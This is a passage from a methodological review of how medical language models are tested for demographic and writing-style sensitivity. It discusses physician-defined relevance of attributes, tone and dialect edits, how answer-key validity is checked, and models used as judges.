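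A difference too small to see in a few cases can affect many people. If a model recommends strong pain relief for 50% of men and 48% of women with the same injuries, 20,000 fewer women than men get that recommendation for every million patients of each sex. Suppose each case is asked once about a man and once about a woman, and the answers favour the man in 6% of cases, favour the woman in 4% and are the same in the rest. A researcher would need about 2,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, far more than the 50 or 150 in most of these studies.

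### Deciding what is relevant before the test

Much of the dispute would be easier to settle if physicians decided which attributes were relevant to each case before anyone ran a model. Several physicians could independently give one of three verdicts for each attribute in each case. The table applies this method to the cases above.

| Case | Attribute changed | Verdict on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
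| Cough from lisinopril at 58 | Sex | Must stay the same |
| Cough from lisinopril at 28 | Sex | May differ, because of possible pregnancy |
| Abdominal pain and faintness at 26 | Sex | Must differ |
| Sudden severe headache | Income | Must stay the same |
| Kidney function from creatinine | Race | Must stay the same |
| Kidney function from creatinine | Sex | Must differ |

When the answer must stay the same, the tester would count changed answers against the model only if they occur more often than between repeated runs of the same question. When the answer must differ, the model would have to get both versions right. The tester would leave out cases where the answer may differ but doesn't have to, and cases where the physicians disagreed.

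Fixing the verdicts in advance prevents a researcher from seeing a flip and then finding a reason to call it bias or good medicine. The physicians could also judge whether each version reads like a real patient, which would meet the reasonable part of Chang and colleagues' objection. Tsintsiper and colleagues came close to this design, but they chose cases where sex was irrelevant, so their test couldn't show whether models take sex into account when it is relevant. They also don't report how often the people who checked the cases disagreed.

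Models can't yet replace the physicians in this step. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asked models whether a patient's gender was relevant to diagnosing a case and whether it was necessary. Llama 3.1 8B labeled gender relevant in none of the neurology cases when the prompt described the model as female, in 33.3% when it described the model as male, and in 50% when it gave the model no gender. GPT-4.1 labeled gender relevant in 16.7% of cases under all three conditions. But one set of answers about lung cases labeled gender necessary in 44.4% and relevant in only 22.2%, which is contradictory because anything necessary to a diagnosis is also relevant to it.

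## How patients phrase their messages

A model's answer may depend on how a patient writes, even when the message doesn't mention the patient's sex, race or income. Here are four invented messages from the man with the cough.

| Style | Message |
|---|---|
| Plain | I started lisinopril six weeks ago and now I have a dry cough. Should I see a doctor? |
| Hedged | I think I started lisinopril six weeks ago and now I sort of have a dry cough. I'm not sure if I should see a doctor? |
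| Emotional | Oh god, I started lisinopril six weeks ago and now I have a really awful dry cough! Should I see a doctor? |
| Typing errors | i started lisinpril six weeks ago an now i have a dry cough. shoud i see a doctor |

If the advice differs between these messages, the model may lack robustness. It may also be unfair, because some groups of patients hedge, use slang or misspell words more than others. As in the earlier example of homeless patients, a model that makes more mistakes with hedged messages would make more mistakes with the groups that hedge most, even if it has no information about which group a patient belongs to.

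### Nine edits to the same messages

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues made nine kinds of edit to patients' questions, most meant to imitate a group of patients. They used Llama-3-8B for four of them: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges to imitate health anxiety, and adding exclamations and words like "really" to imitate a dramatic personality. They made the other five with simple rules, such as adding typing errors or stray spaces to imitate patients with limited English or little experience of computers.

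The questions came from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 posts on a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test, referral or other medical resource. The table covers the advice to manage at home, and its figures are percentage points above the variation between repeated answers to the original question.

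| Edit | Advice on self-care changed | Changed towards less care | Changed wrongly towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional ("colorful") language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
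| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

On average, the edits changed the advice on self-care in an extra 7.7% of cases and moved it towards less care in an extra 3.8%, so about half of the extra changes were towards more care. Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy didn't change, and they don't claim that any one edit reliably pushes advice in one direction.

A further experiment at temperature zero makes the size of the effect uncertain. The text assumes that repeated answers to the original never differ at this setting, but the results table gives a baseline of 24%. If that baseline is right, emotional language added only 1.5 points and typing errors 0.8, while swapping the gender added 8.5.

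The edits also affected men and women differently. Advice about seeing a clinician changed more often for women under most edits, and more often changed to wrongly telling them to stay away. Advice about self-care changed more often for men, but women were more likely to be wrongly told to look after themselves. When extra spaces were added, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Only about 137 of the cases had a clinician's answer to check against. If half of those patients were women, a gap of seven percentage points would be about five people, and testing four models on the same people doesn't enlarge the sample.

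Differences remained when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. Even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-4 didn't recommend urgent action for any of the cancer patients it guessed were women. It may have guessed "male" because a case sounded urgent, so this result doesn't show that the guess influenced the advice.

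### Eight hundred texts read by people and models

None of this shows how people would respond to the same edits. In MedPerturb, a dataset of 800 texts, Gourabathina and colleagues gave both versions to medical students as well as models.

| Source | Cases | Versions of each case |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from invented cancer patients | 50 | Original, gender swapped, gender removed, hedged, emotional |
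| Reddit posts | 50 | The same five |
| Exam and dermatology cases | 100 | Original, a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, a summary of the patient's replies |

Three of 36 students read each text, and no student saw two versions of one case. The students made the same three decisions as before. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a larger Palmyra-Med each answered the same questions three times. This produced 7,200 answers from students and 28,800 from models.

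On the messages and posts, students recommended self-care about 37% more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test or other resource. Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information to compare how stable the decisions were. It measures how much the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the edited one. The table shows invented results for 100 cases.

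| | Student: yes after | Student: no after | Model: yes after | Model: no after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes before the edit** | 45 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **No before the edit** | 5 | 45 | 1 | 97 |

Half of the student's answers after the edit are "yes", but the share rises to 90% among cases where the first answer was "yes", so the first answer is a good guide to the second. The calculation compares each cell's actual share with the share expected if the two answers were unrelated. For the student's top left cell, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the actual share is 0.45. Multiplying each actual share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the expected share, then adding up the four cells, gives 0.53 bits out of a maximum of 1.

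The model's score is only 0.04 bits, although it changed fewer answers than the student (2 versus 10). Because it nearly always answers "no", its second answer is easy to predict without knowing the first. Even if it had changed no answers, it would have scored only 0.14 bits.

The students had higher mutual information than the models for nearly all the gender and style edits, and Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to these edits than people are. They chose mutual information because the models' answers were so lopsided, but lopsided answers also lower it. For the conversations and summaries, they instead counted how often an answer changed, and the students' answers changed more often than the models', by about 20 percentage points. A reader who nearly always gives the same answer looks unstable when measured by mutual information, even though their answers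 rarely change. The contrast between style and format may therefore come partly from the choice of measure.

Other figures in the paper suggest that students reacted strongly to emotional language. Their majority answer on self-care matched the models' for 38% of the original cancer messages and 94% of the emotional versions. The models hardly ever recommended self-care for either, so the students must have largely stopped recommending it for the emotional versions.

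A language model told to change only the tone of a message can add a good deal of content. One cancer patient's original message says that she feels lightheaded and almost passed out. In the emotional version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether to go to the emergency room. The hedged version suggests low blood pressure as a cause. Hedging lengthened the Reddit posts from 164 words to 264 on average, whereas in *The Medium is the Message*, an edit also called hedging, made by the same model, added about seven words.

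Summaries had the opposite effect on students, who recommended self-care over 30% more often and resources about 20% less often than for the original cases. The models' recommendations barely changed. But a summary contains only what the AI doctor asked about. In the paper's example, a 45-year-old man with a rash becomes "a patient" of no stated age or sex. Students could reasonably decide differently if they noticed a missing fact or if the summary left out a warning sign. Gourabathina and colleagues found only weak links between students' decisions and standard scores for summary quality, but those scores are based on overlapping words and can stay high when a summary omits one important finding.

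The students are also a doubtful standard of comparison. About a seventh were in their first year, and their agreement with one another (kappa) was between 0.2 and 0.4 for most kinds of text and lower for summaries. This disagreement probably doesn't explain their higher mutual information, because random answers would have reduced it. But it means that "what clinicians would do" often depended on which three students read the case.

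### Replacing the students with physicians

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. They also told GPT-4o, which made the edits, to add at most one or two hedges or intensifiers to a sentence. Three physicians read each version, and the majority answer to the original counted as correct. The first three columns of figures show accuracy on Reddit posts, averaged over the three decisions. The last column covers all sources and four edits (two of gender and two of tone), but only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

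| Reader | Original | Emotional | Hedged | Change when the physicians' majority held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% | −1.3 |

In the last column, a perturbation matters if models change their recommendations when physicians do not. Under this standard, the tester doesn't have to prove that the original and edited texts mean the same thing. If an edit accidentally makes a symptom sound worse, physicians should notice and change their answer, which excludes the case.

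However, removing every case on which the physicians changed their majority answer makes them look stable by design, so their +0.8 cannot be fairly compared with the models' losses. To avoid this, one panel of physicians could select the cases and another could take the test. The models' losses on the remaining cases are still informative, and for Qwen and DeepSeek they are large.

The filter removed between 9% and 27% of the tone edits, depending on the edit and the decision. Some of those edits may have been harmless, because different physicians read the two versions. If each physician independently gave the usual answer 82% of the time, roughly their accuracy on self-care, two panels of three reading the same text would reach different majority answers about 16% of the time.

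The paper reports high agreement among the physicians (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.81 and 0.87), but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Individual physicians matched the majority answer to the original cases 90.5% of the time. With three physicians per case, this implies that any two agreed about 81% of the time, which would limit alpha to at most about 0.62. The published figure may be simple percentage agreement.

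The direction of the errors had also changed since 2025. The edits in *The Medium is the Message* drew attention because they led models to withhold care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two studies used different models and prompts, so neither study is a safe basis for predicting the direction of a current model's errors.

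### When a hedge is evidence

Whether hedging changes the clinical facts depends on what the patient is unsure about. In this invented message, the patient is sure:

*I've taken six 500 mg acetaminophen tablets since this morning, the last at noon. Can I take two more tonight?*

Two more tablets would bring the total to 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum, so the answer is yes for most healthy adults. If the message begins "I think I've taken six", the patient may have taken seven or eight, and two more could exceed the limit. The safe answer is then to count the remaining tablets or wait. If the message is "I'm not sure if I should ask this, but I've taken six", the answer is still yes, because the patient is unsure about asking and not about the dose.

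An example from *Sense and Sensitivity* supports using physicians as the standard. A cancer patient has had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. The hedged version says "some difficulty" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. A week of painful swallowing during cancer treatment needs attention with either wording, and a majority of the physicians wanted both a visit and tests for each version. Four of the five models stopped recommending both when the message was hedged.

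In a less clear example, a patient with stomach pain blames "something somewhat spicy" at lunch, which the hedged version changes to "something possibly spicy". All five models then recommended a test or other resource that they hadn't recommended before, but the majority of physicians didn't. If the food may not have been spicy, though, the harmless explanation is weaker, and a little more caution is defensible. A physician might become more worried but not enough to order a test, and Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent.

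A tester could avoid much of this difficulty by adding hedges only to the request for advice and leaving symptoms, doses and dates unchanged. A separate test could express doubt about an important fact and check whether the model's reply includes a question about it.

### Dialect, fluency and health literacy

Patients' language varies in more than tone. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 MedQA cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered incorrectly 36.5% of the time for the clinician's voice and 46.2% for the two patient voices. All twelve did worse with the patient voices, and the drop was not clearly smaller for larger models.

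Three physicians checked 100 cases and found no lost or altered facts. But the patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The gap was about the same where the accounts added little, which suggests that the extra details aren't the main cause. The model that wrote the accounts also ran at a higher temperature for the patients' voices, so Singh and colleagues don't claim that voice alone explains the result.

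In one case, a shopkeeper has frontotemporal dementia, which causes changes in behaviour and language. Eight of 11 models diagnosed it correctly from the clinical version. When he said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", eight chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations. The paper attributes this to models taking the metaphor for a symptom. That can't be the whole explanation, because eight models also chose Lewy body dementia in the version about money worries, where he says that he "ain't seeing things" and the full original case follows his account.

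Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Among the 11 models that could rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case, having the same model do this first halved the gap. However, 34% of the rewritten accounts gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated. A hospital that used this method would need to keep the patient's own words beside the rewritten version.

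There is less evidence on newer proprietary models. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about treatments both positively ("Does it work?") and negatively ("Does it not work?"). The conclusions matched for 72.0% of these pairs, compared with 76.2% when the same positive question was asked twice, so most of the inconsistency had nothing to do with the framing. The framing effect wasn't significantly larger with plain language, the study's proxy for low health literacy, than with technical language, but this doesn't show that patients who write plainly get equally good answers.

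The patient's language may also affect what a model assumes about local health care. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic but none in Japanese or Hindi, though it rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. Adding a Tokyo location to the English message lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%, and adding a US location to messages in other languages raised it by up to 76.7 percentage points. The model seems to have used language as a clue to where the patient lived. That could harm a Japanese speaker in Chicago, though it could be sensible for a patient in Tokyo. The experiment tested only one set of symptoms, 30 times per condition, so it can't show how common the problem is.

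*Lost in Translation* (2026), the largest recent test of English written as a second language, used 34 open models and 190,911 prompts about writing tasks rather than medicine. A one-point rise in fluency on a four-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality on a five-point scale. Vocabulary and the organization of the message mattered more than surface mistakes. If the same holds in medicine, the usual typing-error tests, which mostly find small effects in recent models, leave out the features of second-language English that affect responses most.

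People who speak a dialect need to check edits written in it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a small GPT-5 model to translate health questions into African American Vernacular English. The model changed "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" to "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." In that dialect "done" usually marks a completed action, so a reader might think the weight loss had stopped. Health literacy and informality are also easy to confuse, but a doctor can write casually and a patient with little medical knowledge can write formally. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual test of medical answers, varies the two separately, so researchers can tell which one affects the response.

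### Are clinicians right to react?

Clinicians' reactions are a good standard only if clinicians respond to the right things. They may ignore a hedge that matters, or take an emotional patient less seriously than they should. *The Medium is the Message* cites earlier research that links a patient's uncertain or emotional tone to differences in care. A model that learned from medical records to treat patients differently because of their tone would react as physicians do and pass the test.

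An experiment could first measure how much physicians disagree about the same message. Two panels would read the original message and a third would read an edited version. Researchers would attribute the third panel's disagreement with the others to the edit only where it exceeded the disagreement between the first two. Real patients should supply the wording, so that the experiment doesn't rely on a language model to imitate how an anxious person writes. Researchers could describe the same symptoms to people of different ages, dialects and levels of education and ask each to write to a doctor.

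To find out whether a reaction to hedged wording is justified, researchers would need to know what happened to the patients afterwards. They could collect old messages about chest pain, match them on age and stated symptoms, and count how many of the senders turned out to be having a heart attack. If the figure were 6% for patients who wrote "chest pain" and 3% for those who wrote "maybe a bit of chest pain", the hedge would be evidence of lower risk. If it were 6% for both, physicians and models would be wrong to give the hedged messages lower priority. The researchers would have to repeat the count within each group of patients, because a hedge may mean less from someone who hedges about everything.

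## Whether physician review can show that the answer still holds

Nearly every test described so far relies on someone to confirm that the edits left the answer key correct. Reviewers have to be very accurate, because the effects that researchers measure are often small. On MedQA, brand names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.2% to 88.4% of 378 questions, and a low rate of key shift could produce the whole drop:

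Questions lost after the swap: 341 − 334 = 7

Questions lost if keys shift in 2% of items: 378 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 6.8

The second line describes a hypothetical model that reads the edited text carefully, answers 90% of questions correctly and loses the mark wherever the edit has made the answer key wrong. Gallifant and colleagues' physicians removed the faulty swaps they noticed, but nobody knows how many they missed. Unless the rate of remaining faulty swaps was well below 2%, GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on MedQA is weak evidence that brand names confuse it.

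Larger drops are harder to explain by key shifts. On MedMCQA, Llama-3-70B lost 40 of 348 questions and GPT-4o lost 14. Key shifts should make a strong model lose at least as many questions as a weak one, because the strong model is more likely to notice the changed facts. They could therefore explain roughly 14 of Llama's lost questions, but probably not the other 26.

### What a clean sample proves

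Physicians seldom have time to check every edit, so researchers give them a sample. If a share *f* of all edits is faulty, a random sample of *n* edits has a (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of containing no faults. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*, which is the highest fault rate that is still plausible when the sample contains no faults.

| Edits checked, none faulty | Highest plausible fault rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
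|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 51 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The 51 clean cases in Cai and colleagues' study therefore leave room for almost three times the fault rate that could explain GPT-4o's result.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every fault, but there is evidence that single reviewers don't. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers written by models, found that individual annotators often missed factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. Medical experts in the study also reviewed 124 passages from MedExpert, an existing dataset, where a model disagreed with the original annotation. They found errors in 78% of the passages that the model had flagged and the annotators had passed. This is not the annotators' overall miss rate, because the experts saw only disputed passages, and some of the errors were arguably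 outside what MedExpert meant to cover. Still, the result shows that one annotator's approval is weak evidence that a passage is free of errors.

If a clinician notices only 70% of faults, a clean sample of 51 is consistent with a fault rate of up to 8.1%. A second clinician helps if an objection from either one counts. Two clinicians who each independently notice 70% of faults will notice 91% between them. A rule that requires both to object would catch only 49%, which is fewer than one clinician would catch alone.

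### Two clinicians and 197 edited questions

The result of a physician review also depends on what counts as an objection, as *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper tested whether 14 models' written reasoning responds to changes in exam questions. The edits included changing the patient's age or sex, adding an irrelevant sentence, negating a finding ("reports" becomes "does not report") and reversing a word for severity ("acute" becomes "chronic"). Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, about 50 of each kind, without knowing which model had answered them.

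According to the abstract, 98.5% of the edits "leave the gold defensible", meaning the keyed answer is still acceptable. If "defensible" means that the keyed answer clearly holds, neither clinician's verdicts alone support a figure that high. The percentages in the paper are enough to reconstruct how the verdicts combined.

| | Clinician B: key holds | Clinician B: ambiguous | Clinician B: key shifted |
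|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A: key holds** | 119 | 55 | 0 |
| **Clinician A: ambiguous** | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| **Clinician A: key shifted** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The 98.5% covers every question except the three that clinician A thought had shifted, so it includes all the ambiguous ones. The paper also reports that the two clinicians never agreed that a question had clearly shifted, but a rule that requires two objections would pass even those three questions. Only 119 questions (60.4%) had a key that both clinicians thought still held.

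If an edit has made a second option equally good, a model can choose that option for sound reasons and still be marked wrong. For 20 questions (10.2%), neither clinician thought the answer key was clearly still correct, and for 78 (39.6%), at least one had doubts. Both rates are far above the 2% that could matter in a brand-name test. Some of the doubts may concern the original question rather than the edit, but we cannot tell how many because the sample contained no unedited questions.

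The clinicians gave the same verdict on 136 questions, or 69%. Given how often each used each verdict, chance would produce 59% agreement, so kappa is only 0.25. They agreed even less about whether the edited text was valid, with a kappa of 0.18. Clinician A called 5.6% of the questions invalid and clinician B called 26.9% invalid.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from clinician B's stricter standard. Clinician A rejected 11 questions as invalid, and B rejected nine of those 11 along with 44 others, so both apparently recognized the worst edits. A short training session with agreed examples might have removed much of the difference.

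Two clinicians also classified the study's types of edit by whether a model should react to them, and they agreed perfectly (kappa 1.00). But clinicians who agree about types of edit may still disagree about particular questions, so reporting only that figure could make the edits seem better validated than they are.

The 98.5% is also less relevant to reversed facts than it seems. About a quarter of the sampled questions had only an irrelevant sentence added, although Xu and colleagues describe the figure as a result about edits that change clinical evidence. If both clinicians judged that the answer key still held for all of those roughly 50 questions, they both judged that it held for only about 69 of the other 147, or 47%. The sample also left out questions with a deleted sentence, although deletion changed more answers than any other question edit in eight of the nine main open models.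 A deleted sentence may have contained the finding that decided the answer.

Both clinicians work in the anaesthesiology department of the same hospital, but the exam questions cover all of medicine. They may have missed changes in the correct answer that a specialist in the relevant field would have caught.

### When a reversed fact leaves the key standing

Even with these limits, the check suggests that reversing a clinical fact often does not make any other option a better answer. Many of the edits had reversed such a fact, but clinician A, the more lenient of the two, saw a clear shift in the answer key in three questions, and clinician B saw none.

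Xu and colleagues give the example of a MedMCQA question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The options are acetazolamide (the keyed answer), dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. The edit changes "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that affects people who live at high altitude. Doctors have also used acetazolamide for it, and none of the other options is a standard treatment. Llama 3.1 8B kept its answer, which is still the best of the four, but its reasoning was still about the acute form.

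A negated finding can leave a question without a clear answer, as when the man on lisinopril loses his cough:

*A 58-year-old man with hypertension started lisinopril six weeks ago and does not have a dry cough. His chest X-ray is normal. Which drug should he take instead: enalapril, labetalol, losartan or ramipril?*

He no longer has a reason to switch. One physician might say the answer key is still correct, because losartan would still treat his blood pressure and no other option is clearly better. Another might call the question ambiguous, because enalapril and ramipril would now work just as well. Reasonable disagreements like this may explain how two clinicians reach a kappa of 0.25.

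A model that still answers "losartan" here hasn't made a clear mistake. Researchers therefore can't count an unchanged answer as a failure just because they reversed a fact. Physicians must first agree that the correct answer changes and what the new answer is. The earlier case of the pregnant woman, where labetalol replaces losartan, meets that condition.

Xu and colleagues allow for this by also checking whether the model's reasoning mentions the edit. In 72.9% of cases where they changed age, sex, a negation or severity, the eleven open models neither mentioned the change nor altered their answer. The models may have failed to process the change, though a model could also use a detail without writing it down.

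### Rating the harm of a changed answer

The clinicians also rated 75 changed answers, each from one randomly chosen model. Clinician A judged 17.3% of them harmful and clinician B judged 33.3% harmful. Both judged the same ten answers (13.3%) harmful, and their kappa was 0.39. If each had chosen at random at their own rate, they would have overlapped on about four, so the ratings carry some information.

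The 13.3% is based on only 75 answers, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 7% to 23%. The figure would also rise to 37.3% if it included every answer that either clinician called harmful. A hospital might reasonably prefer the higher count, since one clinician may have noticed a harm that the other missed.

These percentages are also shares of changed answers, and most answers didn't change. If a model changes its answer on 10% of edited questions, and 13% to 37% of those changes are harmful, then 1.3% to 3.7% of edited questions lead to a harmful change. Even that range can't serve as a rate for patients, because the edited questions are exam questions with a reversed fact, which patients don't send.

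The paper's example of a harmful flip is a case resembling sepsis that a model reclassified as non-urgent after a change in the patient's demographics. According to the appendix, however, the 75 answers came only from questions with an irrelevant sentence, a negation or a reversed severity, so it is unclear whether the clinicians rated this example.

Physicians are hard to replace for this task. Xu and colleagues also used a program to look for harmful flips by searching the answers for 18 terms, such as "cancer" and "sepsis". It flagged only two of the 75, because a dangerous treatment choice often contains none of those words. For example, it would miss a model's switch from labetalol to losartan for a pregnant woman.

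### Faults in the original questions

Some questions are faulty before anyone edits them. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google recruited 18 US primary care physicians to re-examine all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, with at least three physicians per question. They first chose one or more acceptable answers without seeing the key and noted whether the question referred to anything missing, such as an image. They then saw the key and could revise their answers.

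| Fault | Share of questions, by unanimous vote |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% |
| Key probably wrong | 2.9% |
| More than one correct answer | 0.7% |

These figures add up to 7.4% if no question falls into two groups. At that rate, a 378-question test would contain 28 faulty questions, four times the seven that GPT-4o lost. When a majority vote was enough to exclude a question, the physicians excluded up to 20.9%. The unanimous figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers simulated panels of three by drawing at random from each question's raters, and the same physician could fill all three places.

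In *Medmarks*, a practising physician gives examples of questions with missing information. One MedQA question asks about a woman's nails and refers to a photograph that isn't there. Another asks how to treat a man with chest pain and an irregular pulse, but the tracing of his heart's rhythm is missing. A MedMCQA question asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, but its options are just the letters A, B, C and D, with no angles.

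A fault in the original question affects both versions, so it doesn't by itself lower the score after an edit. But it can make the answer unstable. A model that can't see the photograph has to guess, and a trivial change of wording may change its guess. The Google team's model made a disproportionate share of its mistakes on the faulty questions, and its answers to them were less consistent.

An edit can also repair a question. "Blockers are indicated in", another MedMCQA item in *Medmarks*, probably refers to beta-blockers. A language model asked to paraphrase it might add the missing "beta", and the tested model's score would then rise for a reason unrelated to robustness.

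The relabelling also shows how much the key influences physicians. Their answers to the same question overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key and by about 75% afterwards. Some had presumably recognized a mistake, while others may have deferred to the key. In either case, a reviewer who sees the key from the start will probably approve more questions than one who has to answer first.

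### Models as checkers

Many researchers have a language model check the edits because physicians' time is expensive, but the verdict then depends on the model. In *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, Adiba and Beheshti (2025) used versions of GPT-4o to write medical questions that varied the patient's age, sex and location. Five models then compared each question with its source and scored it from 1 to 5. The table shows the mean scores for factual consistency, grouped by the dataset the original questions came from.

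| Model used as judge | EquityMedQA | DiversityMedQA | Nurse Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.78 | 4.62 | 4.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.61 | 3.94 | 4.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.62 | 4.07 | 4.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.41 | 4.46 | 4.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.90 | 4.89 | 4.98 |

For DiversityMedQA, whose source questions are altered MedQA items, Mistral 7B gave nearly perfect scores, while GPT-4.1 scored the same questions nearly a point lower. No physician scored them, so nobody can say which model was right. GPT-4o gave higher scores than GPT-4.1 on all three of the study's criteria in all three datasets. It may have favoured text it had written, although Mistral's scores for factual consistency were higher still.

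A test can also have a high mean rating and still contain enough faulty questions to distort its results. The mean would be 4.89 if 97.25% of questions were rated 5 and the other 2.75% were rated 1. With that many worthless questions, a test could show a drop as large as GPT-4o's even if the edit itself had no effect.

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had twelve physicians and then ten language models grade the same 840 texts. Language models had written the texts, which included summaries of radiology reports and Spanish translations of hospital notes, and the researchers had asked them to put errors of varying severity in most of them. When the task was to separate safe texts from unsafe ones, GPT-4o caught 83.5% of the unsafe texts and passed 86.1% of the safe ones.

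Several physicians had graded each of 90 texts, so the researchers could compare GPT-4o with a single physician. They concluded that GPT-4o's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) for matching the majority grade was at most 5 points below the physician's. This was a fairly strict test of GPT-4o, because the physician's own grade counted toward the majority.

Aali and colleagues' models mostly looked for contradictions between a text and its source, while a reviewer of edited questions must also decide whether an edit changes the best answer. But suppose a model were equally good at finding edits that change the answer, and 8 of 378 edited questions were faulty in this way. It would flag about 58 questions, including about seven of the faulty ones, and miss one. Physicians could then read those 58 questions instead of all 378, but they would also have to read some of the questions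 the model passed to find out how many faults it misses.

The same study trained GPT-4o further for this task. Afterwards the model passed more of the safe texts (90.6%) but caught fewer of the unsafe ones (79.2%). A tester would probably prefer the original version, because a physician can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes but will never see a fault that the model missed.

The order of the two checks matters too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes using models to search for wrong answer keys in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. A physician on the team then reviewed seven of the keys the models had flagged and agreed with the models every time. But the physician had chosen the seven cases and read the models' criticism along with each one, which makes agreement more likely. Even if the seven had been chosen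 at random, up to 35% of the models' objections could plausibly have been wrong.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be better at the task. A judge could still share a weakness with the model under test. If both treat "heart conduction disorder" and "arrhythmia" as synonyms, the judge will approve the swap and the tested model will pass.

### Reviewing only the flips

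Researchers with little time often ask physicians to review only the questions where the model's answer changed or was wrong. This can show which apparent errors aren't real. *Med-V1* (2026) introduced two small models that judge whether a research article supports a medical claim. Two annotators re-examined 200 of the models' apparent errors and decided that 68% of one model's and 71% of the other's weren't real failures, because either the model's answer was acceptable or the claim was poor. But the annotators looked only at apparent errors, so they couldn't find wrong answers that a faulty label had marked as correct.

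The problem is worse when someone uses the flips to estimate how many edits are faulty. Suppose the correct answer has changed in 40 of a test's 1,000 edited questions, or 4%. The test is given to two models, one that responds to the changed facts and one that mostly doesn't.

| | Attentive model | Inattentive model |
|---|---|---|
| Flips among the 40 questions with a shifted key | 36 | 4 |
| Flips among the 960 sound questions | 40 | 40 |
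| Share of reviewed flips with a shifted key | 47% | 9% |
| Shifted keys that nobody reviews | 4 | 36 |

A physician who reviews only the flips would find the edits very unreliable in the first model's test and fairly good in the second's, although both models answered the same questions. The physician would also miss the 36 outdated answers that the inattentive model kept and got credit for, which may be its most dangerous mistakes.

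Reviewing a random sample of the edited questions avoids this. In a sample of 200, physicians should find about eight whose correct answer has changed, whichever model took the test. They should still review the questions on which a model changed its answer, because only that review can show which of the model's apparent failures are real.

### A procedure for review

A better review would have the physician make each judgement separately and reveal information in stages. The table shows one way to do this for each question.

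| Stage | What the physician sees | What the physician decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One version of the question, without the key | Which options are acceptable, and is any information missing? |
| 2 | The same version with the key | Is the key the single best answer? |
| 3 | The same version | Could a patient or clinician write this in ordinary care? |
| 4 | The key and another option, with no indication of which one a model chose | Could a patient come to harm from the other option? |

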